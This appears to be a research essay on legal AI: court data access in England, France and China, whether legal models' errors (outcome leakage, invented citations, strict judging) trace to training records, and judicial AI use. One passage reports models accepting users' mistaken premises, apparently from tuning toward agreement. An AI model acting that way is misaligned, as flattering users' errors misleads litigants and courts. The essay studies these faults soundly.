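### The Courtsdesk archive

The limits on English court data became a subject of political argument in February 2026. Since 2020, a private company called Courtsdesk had been taking the lists and results of magistrates' court cases from HMCTS and turning them into a searchable service for journalists. By the company's count, more than 1,500 journalists had used it. In November 2025 HMCTS told Courtsdesk that it was ending the arrangement, and later instructed the company to delete the data.

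The courts minister, Sarah Sackman, told the House of Commons on 10 February that Courtsdesk had broken its agreement by passing data to an AI company in at least 700 cases. She said the data included defendants' addresses and dates of birth, and that Courtsdesk had accepted this was a breach (Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament). Opposition MPs replied that ministers had ignored 16 letters from the company. They also said an independent archive was valuable because the courts' own lists were right only about 4 percent of the time. Sackman's department had not reported the breach to the data protection regulator because an official had advised that it wasn't serious enough, although Sackman called it incredibly serious.

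On 18 February, before Courtsdesk had deleted anything, government lawyers asked it to hold off, according to *Between a Rock and a Hard Case* by the company's founder, Leahy (2026). Nine days later, Sackman (2026) confirmed in *Law Reporting*, a written answer to Parliament, that the archive still existed. She had met Leahy and was considering restoring the service if the company could show it would protect the data. She also said that Courtsdesk had agreed to keep court data for no more than six months, which would have ruled out any archive. No final settlement seems to have followed.

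The archive never contained judgments or filings, so a developer of legal AI would have lost little text without it. But magistrates' courts publish almost no reasons, so lists and results are nearly all the public data on their cases. The dispute also led to new rules. Since July 2026, anyone who wants to analyse the court lists by machine has had to submit a data protection assessment and get a panel's approval (HMCTS (2026)). The government may charge for this, since HMCTS was still working out a payment model when it consulted companies in February.

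The Law Gazette reports that the new scheme offers a one-year experimental licence and a three-year commercial one. Experimental licence holders can't release a product to the public, and projects that HMCTS considers high-risk can get only this licence. Those projects include fully automated legal advice, profiling judges, predicting decisions directly for a client or consumer, and influencing someone's choice about whether to sue.

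An app that told the warehouse worker whether her claim was worth bringing would fall into the last two groups. The caution is understandable, because a wrong answer could make her lose the claim. But an app for people who can't afford a lawyer would be labelled high-risk, while a law firm's forecasting tool for its own lawyers might not be, depending on how officials interpret the label.

### France: open judgments, protected judges

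French law has required courts to make their judgments available free of charge since 2016. The Court of Cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, runs the Judilibre database. Developers can download its decisions through an API and reuse them, even commercially. Judilibre opened in 2021 with the Court of Cassation's own rulings and added civil rulings from the courts of appeal in 2022. Most trial courts were scheduled to join later, including the labour courts, where a warehouse worker would claim unpaid overtime. Before publication, the courts remove the names of parties and witnesses but normally keep judges' names.

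In March 2019 France made it a crime to reuse the identity of judges or court clerks in order to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The ban also covers reuse that has this effect, even if the developer had another purpose. For example, the law forbids using software to find out how often a particular judge rejects vague overtime claims.

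France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban on profiling judges, accepting that profiling could expose them to pressure and encourage litigants to shop for a favourable court. The ban reduces the software's accuracy less than it would in the United States, because panels decide many French cases and publish no dissents, which makes it hard to infer any one judge's views from a ruling.

The argument against the ban is that it stops the public from checking judges for bias. Boyd and colleagues compared American judges by the party of the president who appointed them, and it would be risky to repeat that comparison on French judges by name. The ban also takes a tool away from newcomers, while large firms that appear before the same court every week already know its judges' habits without any software.

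It doesn't remove any judgments from the record, and a developer may still train a model on all of Judilibre. But the parties' written arguments are not public. French judgments summarise each side's claims, so the training data contains the arguments only in the court's words.

### China: the record that shrank

China once published more judgments than any other country. From 2014 the Supreme People's Court required courts at every level to post their judgments on China Judgments Online, with exceptions for state secrets, juvenile crime, divorce and most cases that ended in mediation. The site passed 100 million documents in 2020. Researchers built large datasets from it, including CAIL2018, which contains more than 2.6 million criminal cases for training models to predict charges and sentences.

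China's courts then posted fewer judgments online, adding about 19 million documents in 2020 and about 5 million in 2023, by widely reported counts. Judgments already online also disappeared, and lawsuits against government agencies became particularly hard to find. Officials cited privacy and the misuse of data, while critics suspected that the courts wanted to avoid embarrassment. Late in 2023 the Supreme People's Court told courts to build a database of judgments that only court staff could use. After a public outcry, it opened a separate collection to everyone, which began with only a few thousand selected cases.

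Developers with the right connections could still get judgments. *YuLan* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a general language model that a team at Renmin University in Beijing trained from scratch, partly on judgments from China Judgments Online that the team had obtained through "a private and secure channel". The paper doesn't explain who provided the access or whether others could get it.

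The judgments came to 3 billion tokens, or 0.2 percent of the training text. If the average judgment has 3,000 tokens, that is about a million judgments, less than 1 percent of those on the site. The team removed court names and case numbers to protect privacy, so nobody can match the judgments to a list of all cases to find which courts or years are missing, as a developer in the United States can with the Federal Judicial Center's database. China doesn't put the parties' filings online, but its judgments, like French ones, usually summarise each side's arguments.

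### Other ways to narrow the field

| | Judgments free to read | Collecting them by program | Filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | Most written opinions | Allowed | Online, at ten cents a page |
| Canada | Most published decisions | CanLII forbids it; small open collections allow it | From the court, case by case |
| England and Wales | Those the courts select, mostly from higher courts | Free licence, after an application | From the court, some only with permission; a pilot in commercial courts |
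| France | A growing share | Allowed, but not to profile judges | Not public |
| China | A reduced selection | Depends on access | Not public |

These rules exclude different people. PACER's fee rises with every document, while England's licence takes the same effort for a hundred judgments as for a hundred thousand. A university team or a small charity could manage that effort far more easily than a $1.18 million bill, so for judgments the English system is probably fairer to small developers than a fee would be. But the English system restricts access by purpose, and the court-list scheme is strictest about tools that advise the public directly.

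Like PACER's fee, CanLII's ban favours insiders. But CanLII can refuse outsiders even if they have money, whereas PACER is open to anyone who pays. Access through a private channel in China is even more exclusive.

Selective publication reduces coverage the most. An American developer can buy the filings that the free archive lacks, but an English developer can't buy reasons that a magistrate never recorded, and a Chinese developer can't buy a judgment that the courts have withdrawn. Dropping the PACER fee wouldn't create reasons that American judges never wrote, but it would make filings free, and these other countries mostly keep theirs offline.

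For that reason, none of the four can show what would happen if developers everywhere could download complaints and briefs for free, but they do show that free judgments alone don't give small developers the record of ordinary disputes.

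## Which errors of legal models can be traced to their training record?

Experiments have traced one common error to the documents a model learned from. Models that forecast cases from judges' opinions pick up hints about the outcome, because judges write their opinions after deciding. Three other errors may come from the training record, but nobody has shown that they do. Models invent case law, they decide test cases more rigidly than judges do, and their answers can change with how someone presents a dispute.

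All of these errors have other possible causes. After pretraining, developers train a model further on examples and ratings of good answers so that it follows requests, a step called instruction tuning. The prompt, the text a user or developer gives the model, also affects the answer. Suppose the worker's lawyer asks a chatbot for ten overtime cases and it makes up three. The model may have been trained on too few overtime opinions, it may have learned in tuning that people prefer a full list to a short one, or the lawyer may have asked for more cases than exist.

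### Facts written after the decision

A judge who dismisses the wage case may write in the facts section that the worker "failed to identify" a week of more than forty hours. A model given this text can predict the result with almost no legal knowledge. In 2023, Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride surveyed more than 150 papers on judgment prediction and concluded that only about 7 percent actually predicted court decisions. In many of the others, models inferred the result from text that the court wrote when it already knew the result.

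*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such hints help. It used 33,158 claims from 13,253 decisions of the UK's employment tribunals, which hear disputes over unpaid wages and dismissals. For each claim, the tested models read a short description, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts, then predicted whether the claimant had won, lost or got some other result. Language models had written the description and the summary from the tribunal's decision, with instructions to keep the outcome out of the summary.

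Annotators with legal training still found hints of the outcome in 289 of the 1,128 test claims, and nearly all the trained models did better on those claims than on the rest. The best simple model relied on 5,000 three-word phrases. Watson and colleagues used a language model to sort the phrases, and it marked 200 as giveaways, including "claimant failed to", which pointed to a loss. They then tested the simple model with and without the giveaways.

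| What the model could use | Score |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 giveaways | 56.1 |
| All phrases in training, but no giveaways in the test | 60.9 |
| No giveaways at all, after retraining | 61.6 |
| Two employment law specialists with the same summaries | about 51 |

The score is macro-F1, which weights the three outcomes equally and is 100 for perfect predictions. With just 4 percent of the phrases, the model beat the specialists, so it was relying on the judges' hindsight. But removing the giveaways before training lowered its score by less than one point, so it could also use other signals.

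The small loss may mean that hindsight matters little, or that the filter missed most of it. Two legal reviewers checked 30 of the phrases and agreed with each other on 73 percent of them, while the language model matched one reviewer, a law professor, on only 53 percent. Some phrases may predict the outcome without reflecting hindsight. "Unauthorised deduction from", which pointed to a win, is part of the usual name for a kind of wage claim, and such claims may often succeed. A filter for phrases also can't restore what a judge left out, such as the worker's four pages about the time clock.

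Watson and colleagues would have preferred the forms that workers and employers file, but researchers can rarely get them. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), which describes an earlier collection of the same tribunals' decisions, gives the same reason for using facts written by judges.

*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect another way, by giving models the same 657 Chinese civil cases in two forms, once with the evidence the parties had submitted and once with the facts as the judge found them. Models had to predict whether the court granted each of the plaintiff's claims in full, granted it in part or rejected it. Claude 3.5 was right 50.8 percent of the time with the evidence and 56.4 percent with the judge's findings. GPT-4o improved from 50.7 to 55.8 percent.

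This gap of five or six points is the best available estimate of how much judges' accounts of the facts inflate a model's score. It could be too low, because the researchers had to extract the lists of evidence from the judgments, so the judge had already influenced the description of each item. The gap for original filings could be larger. The estimate could also be too high, because a judge's findings settle which side's evidence to believe, which is real information about the case even though no litigant has it in advance.

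Two American studies used only documents that existed before the decision. *ClassActionPrediction* (Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues, 2022) uses about 10,800 complaints from class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many. The models had to predict whether the plaintiffs won, with a settlement counted as a win. Human experts were right 53 percent of the time on the same task. In the forecasting work by Lera and colleagues, the model read each case's record up to a given day.

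| Study | What the models read | Right | Always guessing the commonest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Tong and colleagues | Facts found by the judge | 56% | 39% |
| Liu, Tong and colleagues | The parties' evidence | 51% | 39% |
| Semo and colleagues | Complaints | 63–67% | 51% |
| Lera and colleagues | All filings and orders so far | 61% | 45% |

The percentages in the third column aren't comparable, because the countries, courts and possible outcomes differ. The margin over guessing is a little more informative. It is 12 to 16 points for models given the parties' filings, and about 18 for the one given the judge's account of the facts.

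The text of the filings added little to accuracy overall. Lera and colleagues' model was right 58 percent of the time when given only basic details, such as the court, the type of dispute, the kinds of parties and the status of pending motions. Adding the content of the documents, similar earlier cases and the records of the judge and law firms raised this to 61 percent. The gain reached nine points in fairly predictable cases and vanished in the hardest ones. A developer who wants to forecast ordinary lawsuits might therefore get most of this accuracy from data much cheaper than 100,000 full records.

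Large language models can also base a forecast on an outcome they saw in training. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a test on a Social Security appeal that a federal court decided in January 2018. A model told to ignore anything after a cut-off date correctly gave the claimant no chance of winning, but every reason it offered described the court's actual decision. Adding a search tool brought in court records that contained the result. With all records from after the cut-off date blocked, the forecast became 15 percent. This is only one example, but the error plainly comes from the training record, and the instruction to ignore later information didn't prevent it.

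### Invented cases and obscure courts

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that models answer questions about some courts more accurately than others. The researchers drew 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts and asked four models questions such as whether a case existed, who wrote the opinion and whether it affirmed the lower court's ruling. On questions with a checkable answer, GPT-4 was wrong 58 percent of the time and Meta's Llama 2 88 percent.

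Those models are long out of date, but the pattern of their errors is still interesting. They did best on Supreme Court cases, worse on appeals court cases and worst on trial court cases. Among the appeals courts, they did better on those that cover New York, California and Pennsylvania than on those in the middle of the country. Three of the four models made far fewer errors on roughly the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases. The models made more errors on very old and very new decisions than on those in between.

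The proposed explanation is that models do better on cases that appear more often in their training data. Textbooks, news reports and later opinions describe a famous case thousands of times, while a trial court's ruling on one worker's lunch breaks may appear online once. This is plausible, but Dahl and colleagues couldn't count how often each case appeared in the training data, because the developers don't publish it. The explanation also doesn't easily account for the models doing worst on the appeals court in Washington, D.C., which lawyers generally consider the most influential of the appeals courts.

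Some of the questions are also harder for lower court cases. A model can identify the Supreme Court as the deciding court just by recognising the series of books in the citation, but the citation for a trial court case leaves 94 possible courts.

Models still can't cite cases reliably from memory. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) tested 21 models, without search, on about 24,000 questions drawn from 1,000 American opinions. The best model scored below 7 out of 100 at supplying the right citation. On the tasks that depended most on recall, 20 of the 21 gave misleading answers more than 94 percent of the time.

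ChatGPT's invented citations suggest that a shortage of legal text doesn't fully explain legal models' errors. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT's default free model and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as invented if the case didn't exist, or if the name belonged to one case and the volume and page to another. The share of invented citations fell from around 25 percent for the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23 percent for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

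GPT-5.1 was presumably trained on at least as much law as GPT-4o, so the increase more likely comes from tuning or from how the product works. The obscurity of the cited cases doesn't explain it either, because the GPT-3.5 models mostly cited landmark cases and the GPT-4o models cited the least-known ones, yet one of the GPT-4o versions invented the fewest.

Access to documents makes a much bigger difference. When Drozdov and colleagues ran their 13 models without the search tools, the share of questions Claude Opus 4.8 got fully right fell from 42.9 to 8.7 percent, and the average loss across all the models was 22.5 points. In *CLERC* (Hou, Weller and colleagues, 2024), four older models had to write a paragraph of legal analysis from a real opinion. When they also received passages from the cases the judge had cited, their average rate of false citations fell from 40.6 to 5.1 percent.

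There is good experimental evidence that training data affects how well search programs retrieve cases. Hou and colleagues removed a citation from a passage of an opinion and had programs look for the missing case. The best ready-made method put it in the first ten results 11.7 percent of the time. A small general model reached 18.6 percent after the researchers trained it on legal examples, and a similar model pretrained on legal text reached 23.2 percent after the same training. These two models differ mainly in their pretraining, so legal pretraining probably added about 4.6 percentage points. Hou and colleagues did not test whether legal pretraining helps more with prominent courts than with obscure ones.

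A model that looks up a case can also fail because the case is missing from the database it searches. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson built a test for programs that check citations, and 132 of its genuine citations were missing from CourtListener's lookup. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 65.9 percent of these as fake. GPT-5, which more often searched elsewhere, misclassified 25 percent. These errors come from gaps in the part of the free record that the models search, not the part they trained on.

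The same mistake could hurt people who rely on the rulings that are hardest to find. If a prisoner cites the First Circuit's pepper-spray ruling, which McAlister found missing from the main databases, a program that treats a failed search as proof that a case is fake would wrongly flag his citation as invented. GPT-5's lower rate suggests that a stronger model reduces that risk, and a more complete archive would reduce it too.

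No test from 2025 or 2026 seems to report error rates by court for current models with retrieval. The nearest substitute is Drozdov and colleagues' breakdown of results by area of law. Averaged over all the models, 44.2 percent of health law answers were fully correct, compared with 14.9 percent of family law answers. Family disputes go mainly to state courts, whose records are the hardest to collect, so sparse training data could explain the gap. But the family law questions may also have been harder, perhaps because different lawyers wrote them.

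The evidence is equally mixed on whether a lack of local text causes errors abroad. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) checked 5,140 citations of legal provisions by 15 models. Only 1.6 percent of the cited provisions didn't exist, but another 45.2 percent were real but didn't support the claim. GPT-5.4 was right 90.3 percent of the time and the weakest model 23.1 percent. All the developers had roughly the same Colombian law available online, so differences this large must come mainly from something else, such as model size, tuning or how much of that law each developer collected.

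*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. That count depends on how many people now use AI and how many fail to check its work, as well as on how often models are wrong.

### Models as judges

In 2025 Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's ruling followed precedent. The judges' decisions depended more on sympathy than on precedent, while GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy.

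In a 2026 follow-up, Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a car accident case that 61 federal judges had decided in another experiment. The issue was which state's law applied. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so about half the time.

The training record may explain why the model followed precedent in the war crimes case. In their opinions, judges present each result as a consequence of the law and don't write that they felt sorry for someone. A model that learned about judging from opinions would learn that account. Law students, who also learn from opinions, followed precedent in the case too.

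But students also spend years learning to apply rules in exams, which resembles instruction tuning more than pretraining. Developers tune models to follow instructions and stay neutral, which could make them apply the law strictly regardless of their pretraining data. Posner and Saran tried prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like a human judge, with little success. This makes the prompt a less likely cause, but their results can't distinguish the effects of pretraining from those of tuning.

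It is also debatable whether strictness is an error. If precedent clearly favoured the warehouse worker, she would be better off with GPT-5 than with a judge who found her employer's manager more likeable. But a strict judge can rule well only if it has the relevant law, and in these experiments the researchers supplied it.

Models do much worse when they have to find the law and build the judgment themselves. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports on models that sat the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. No model wrote a consistent judgment based on the right provisions, even with access to a full legal research system. Every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, although the examiners thought the style and language were excellent.

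Training on a lot of text that sounds like a judgment and very little about Polish procurement law would produce this combination. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and long arguments from a detailed code may have been too hard for them in any field. Supporting the training explanation would require showing that the same models did better on an equally technical subject with more training text.

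Koenecke and colleagues raise the more serious possibility that a tool trained on biased rulings could pass the bias on to the judges who use it. Those judges' new rulings would then become training data. This could happen if some past judges were biased against certain defendants, or if records from biased courts were easier to get. Koenecke and colleagues argue for this mechanism but don't test it. The supply of opinions does differ widely between courts, but that doesn't show that any court's habits appear in a model's decisions.

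### How a party presents the dispute

People without legal training often ask questions based on a mistake, and a model may accept it. Dahl and colleagues asked models for the year in which the Supreme Court overruled cases it had never overruled, and for details of dissents that no judge had written. The models often supplied an answer. Llama 2 rarely did, but this was frequently because it wrongly denied that the case or the judge existed.

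Instruction tuning is the obvious alternative explanation. People who rate answers tend to prefer agreement, and a model trained on their ratings can learn to accept what a user says. The training record may also matter, since a model that hasn't learned a case's history can't correct a user's mistake about it. These tests don't distinguish between the two explanations.

A related problem appears when only one side presents evidence, as in some of the Chinese cases that Liu, Tong and colleagues used, where the defendant submitted none. The table shows how often six models correctly predicted the court's rulings from the evidence.

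| Result in court | Both sides submitted evidence | The defendant submitted none |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff won everything | 50% | 76% |
| Plaintiff lost everything | 28% | 12% |

When the defendant was silent, the models nearly always failed to predict the cases in which the judge still rejected the plaintiff's claims. GPT-4o, one of the two best models, was right on only 30 percent of them. Predicting that an unopposed claim will succeed is sensible, so some of these errors were reasonable. The sample is also small, since the plaintiff lost everything in just 94 cases and the defendant had submitted evidence in many of those. But judges evidently found weaknesses in the claims that the models' predictions did not reflect.

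The two models with extra legal training did especially badly in the cases plaintiffs lost. They were correct in about 5 and 2 percent of them, compared with 13 percent for a general model of the same size. The simpler explanation is that these two models were poor at almost everything in the test, perhaps because their developers had tuned them on short questions and answers. But a record full of undefended claims that succeeded could also teach a model to accept plaintiffs' claims.

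The order and length of the arguments could matter too. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues had models compare pairs of chatbot answers. The models sometimes changed their choice when the two answers swapped places, and some preferred a longer answer that only repeated itself. GPT-4, the strongest, was less susceptible to these biases. If such a model judged the wage case, the company might gain from filing the opening brief, and from having 57 pages of briefs against the worker's 28. These biases aren't specific to legal models, so they are unlikely to come from legal records.

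Researchers who test for order effects also have to allow for inconsistent answers. In early 2025 Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme asked leading models which side should win in 500 disputes based on real cases. The models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. Unless researchers run each ordering many times, they will mistake some of this random variation for an order effect.

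The best evidence on the quality of the writing in briefs concerns human judges. *Does Lawyering Matter?* analyses employment cases and finds that sentence length didn't predict who won, and that word choice mattered far less than citations. Finding the right citations takes money, and large firms have Westlaw, many hours of lawyers' time and private collections of their old briefs. A model trained to prefer briefs that resemble past winners would therefore tend to favour clients who can pay for these resources, even without data about their wealth.

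Lera and colleagues' results are mildly reassuring. Knowing which law firms were involved added little to their forecasts once the model had the case record and similar earlier cases. But they point out that a firm's influence may already show in how its lawyers wrote the facts.

For people without lawyers, the problem may be inaccuracy more than bias. *Does Lawyering Matter?* cites a study in which complaints by self-represented litigants were slightly worse predictors of outcomes than basic case data unrelated to the merits. A forecasting tool would then have little useful information about their cases, whatever its bias.

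Nobody seems to have published an experiment that rewrites the same legal argument in better or worse prose and compares the decisions of models with different training records. Any link between this error and the training record is therefore a guess.

### Separating the causes

A study that varied the training record, the instruction tuning and the prompt independently could show how much each contributes to a legal model's errors. The researcher would start from an open model that has had no instruction tuning and train several copies on different but equally long collections of legal text. One copy might be trained only on opinions, another on opinions and both sides' briefs, and a third on the same mix with more trial court rulings. Each copy would then go through several kinds of tuning, such as one that rewards complete answers and one that rewards admitting ignorance. Every resulting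 version would answer the same questions under several prompts.

Suppose that two collections and two kinds of tuning gave these rates of wrong answers about trial court cases. The figures are invented:

| Training text | Tuned to give complete answers | Tuned to admit ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Few trial court opinions | 60% | 20% |
| Many trial court opinions | 40% | 15% |

Training on more trial court opinions cut errors by 20 points under the first kind of tuning and 5 under the second, an average of 12.5. Changing the tuning cut errors by 40 points in the first row and 25 in the second, an average of 32.5, so tuning had the larger effect in this example. Researchers can't make this calculation by studying finished products, because each product has only one combination of training and tuning.

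Even with this design, famous cases would differ from obscure ones in more ways than repetition. To isolate the effect of repetition, the researcher could write a few hundred fictional rulings and randomly assign each to appear once, ten times or a hundred times in the training text. If the models later made fewer mistakes about the rulings that appeared more often, repetition would be the cause, since nothing else would differ systematically.

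To test whether the presentation of a dispute affects a model's answer, each case should appear with the plaintiff first and with the defendant first, and in plain and polished versions with identical facts and citations. Every version would need many runs, because Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's results suggest that a model can give different answers to the same legal question.

Watson and colleagues' experiment is a small version of this approach for judgment prediction, because they removed the hints first from the test alone, then from the training data too. The natural next step is to compare forecasts based on an opinion's facts with forecasts based on the parties' papers in the same American cases. If each record were the size of the wage case's, 2,000 would cost $23,600 now and $28,320 from January, and the opinions would be free.

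If exactly one of the two forecasts was correct in 30 percent of those cases, the margin of error on the gap between them would be about 2.4 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a gap of five or six points, as in the Chinese cases. But the sample could include only cases in which a judge wrote an opinion, so it would leave out the one-line rulings that decide most motions.

These experiments would work only on open models. Outsiders can find out whether the leading commercial models invent trial court rulings or favour the first brief, but they can't trace either fault to its source without the companies' help.

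## What follows for courts that use AI to help decide cases?

Courts that use AI should first test it on their own closed cases and measure the results separately for people without lawyers. Most public rules for American judges cover checking what AI writes, not testing the tool beforehand, so a tool can do well on average but badly for those litigants without anyone noticing. Courts could run these tests more cheaply than anyone else, because they hold every filing and pay nothing to read it.

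### What judges use AI for

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a short survey sent in December 2025 to 502 federal judges, chosen at random from 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. Of the 112 who replied (22 percent), more than 60 percent had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22 percent used one weekly or daily.

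| Task | Judges who use AI for it |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting letters, talks and other papers outside cases | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Drafting orders, opinions and other case documents | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

With 110 judges answering this question, 1.8 percent is two people. The figures are rough for other reasons too. Judges who like AI may have been more likely to reply, or judges who use it may have been reluctant to say so. Fifteen judges said they don't use AI in their work, although they had reported elsewhere in the survey that they sometimes do. Several didn't know what their staff did.

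Law clerks and other staff seem to use AI somewhat more than judges, and nearly 40 percent of the judges said someone in their chambers used it for research. One judge's clerk wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases cited in the AI version were fake.

The most popular tools were Westlaw's, which 38 percent of the judges had used, followed by ChatGPT with 29 percent. So the AI tools that judges use most search the same publisher's collection that well-paid lawyers search.

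Legal research can also influence a ruling. If Westlaw's tool returns six dismissals of complaints like the warehouse worker's but misses the one-line orders that let similar complaints proceed, it has influenced the judge, even though the judge would accurately select "legal research" on the survey.

### Two rulings withdrawn

Two federal judges withdrew rulings in 2025 after litigants pointed out errors, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. In New Jersey, a law school intern for Judge Julien Neals had used ChatGPT for research, and Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* reports that the resulting order contained made-up quotations from cases. In Mississippi, a clerk for Judge Henry Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile information from the docket. The court then posted an early draft that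 hadn't gone through the usual review. The errors in the two rulings included misquoted state law, references to people who had nothing to do with the case, and invented quotes from defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

The more likely causes of this are that a model generated false material and people didn't check it. The price of court records is not to blame, because Wingate's clerk had the docket and a chambers can read any case it wants.

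It matters more here that the litigants found the errors, because a litigant with a lawyer and a Westlaw subscription is better placed to notice a false quotation than a prisoner with neither. People who suspect AI of writing their ruling also can't get compensation from the judge. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports that a federal court found a judge immune from such a suit, so the practical remedy is to ask for a correction or appeal.

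Neals now bans clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions and orders. Wingate requires a second, independent review of every draft, with a printed copy of each cited case attached. His rule should catch nearly every invented case, but it can't reveal real cases that the tool missed.

### Drafting tools on trial

Some state courts are testing programs that do more than search. The best documented is Learned Hand, a start-up's tool that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to write research memos and draft orders. LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, a CalMatters investigation, found that the Los Angeles County Superior Court had signed a contract worth about $314,000. Six of its judges and their research attorneys use the tool, mainly in civil cases, to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, which are a judge's provisional decisions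 before a hearing. In Riverside County, seven attorneys use it for research memos under a $10,000 agreement.

The Los Angeles court says it tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided. The contract also allows tests on live cases, and it covers two kinds of criminal motion, requests to exclude evidence and requests by convicted people to reopen their cases. Neither court would say whether the plaintiffs know. The company says it tests for bias and accuracy but hasn't published results. The Los Angeles court described its own standard only in general terms, as what it would expect of a law clerk.

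Private arbitration has gone further. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that administers arbitrations, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that both sides agree to settle on documents alone. The program assesses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and can change before issuing. The association says its developers used more than 1,500 past construction awards to train it.

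This is a sensible place to start because the disputes resemble one another, nobody has to judge whether a witness is lying, and the association owns the record it needs. But arbitration awards are mostly private, so a builder who loses can't read the 1,500 awards to see whether they usually favoured the other side.

### The rules so far

The federal judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to all its judges and staff on 31 July 2025. It hasn't published the text, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described the guidance in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley. The guidance recommends that judges not delegate core functions such as deciding cases, that they check all AI output independently, and that they take extreme care with new legal questions. It also recommends that they consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom. The letter says the guidance covers the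 purchase of AI tools, but doesn't mention asking what data a tool was trained on or how it performs for different litigants.

In September 2026 Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the judiciary's AI task force, said the task force had prepared 30 recommendations and would probably offer more within a year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. For now, each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, as a federal judge explained in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). Among the judges Jaitley and colleagues surveyed, about a quarter had no official policy for their chambers and a fifth banned AI outright. A separate effort to write formal rules about AI in litigation is close to being shelved, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As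 Attys, Judges Protest*.

States have moved faster. In October 2025, New York issued an interim policy for judges and staff that covers court work on any device (Bloomberg Government, *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff*, 2025). California Courts (2025) summarises a model policy under which users must correct errors and biased output, and courts must disclose when AI produced a substantial part of something they give the public. Los Angeles and Riverside adopted weaker policies that require disclosure only if AI wrote the whole document, so a judge who changes one sentence of an AI draft need not disclose it.

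Of these rules, the European Union's AI Act is the strictest about data. A system counts as high-risk if it is meant to help a court research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case, or if it is meant for similar use in arbitration. Tools for purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments, are not high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems will have to train and test them on data that is relevant and sufficiently representative, and to tell users how accurate the systems are. These requirements were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027.

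Brazil has a similar scheme. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) explain in *JudgeGPT* that it bans some court uses of AI, such as predicting from someone's personality whether they will reoffend, and adds safeguards to others.

The "sufficiently representative" standard is vague, but it at least raises the question of coverage bias. A developer who trained a tool on published opinions would have to explain why those opinions represent the people who will appear before the court. No comparable duty seems to apply to the tools American judges use.

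### Where a tool is likely to be weakest

A tool that draws on the affordable record would probably do worst in cases where the parties are poor and opinions are rare, because that record covers those cases least. This is an inference, since nobody seems to have published the accuracy of a court's AI tool for litigants with and without lawyers, and laboratory experiments have had trouble separating the effects of training data from those of tuning.

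Neither the warehouse worker nor her employer can usually check what Learned Hand's underlying models were trained on. The court probably can't find out either, since a start-up that rents the models is unlikely to know.

Scale is a better reason than secrecy to treat AI models differently from law clerks. Secrecy alone isn't a good reason, because litigants have never had a right to this kind of information about clerks. They don't see the memo a clerk writes for the judge, and nobody asks which cases the clerk read at law school. But a clerk with a mistaken idea about overtime complaints affects one judge's cases for a year or two. If hundreds of courts rent the same model, they may all make the same mistake, and an appeals judge using it may not notice.

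### A score from the wrong docket

Suppose a company tells a court that its tool recommends the right result 82.5 percent of the time. The figure is an average, and it depends on the mix of cases in the company's test:

overall accuracy = (share of commercial cases × accuracy on them) + (share of self-represented cases × accuracy on them)

Say the tool is right in 90 percent of commercial cases and 65 percent of cases with a self-represented party. The company tested it on a collection that was 70 percent commercial, perhaps because those filings were easiest to get. The court's docket is only 20 percent commercial. For 1,000 cases each, the invented numbers work out like this:

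| | Company's test | Court's docket |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial cases | 700, with 70 errors | 200, with 20 errors |
| Self-represented cases | 300, with 105 errors | 800, with 280 errors |
| Right overall | 82.5% | 70% |

The tool is the same in both columns, and the company hasn't lied. But the court will get 300 wrong recommendations per 1,000 cases instead of the 175 it expected, and 280 of the 300 will concern people without lawyers.

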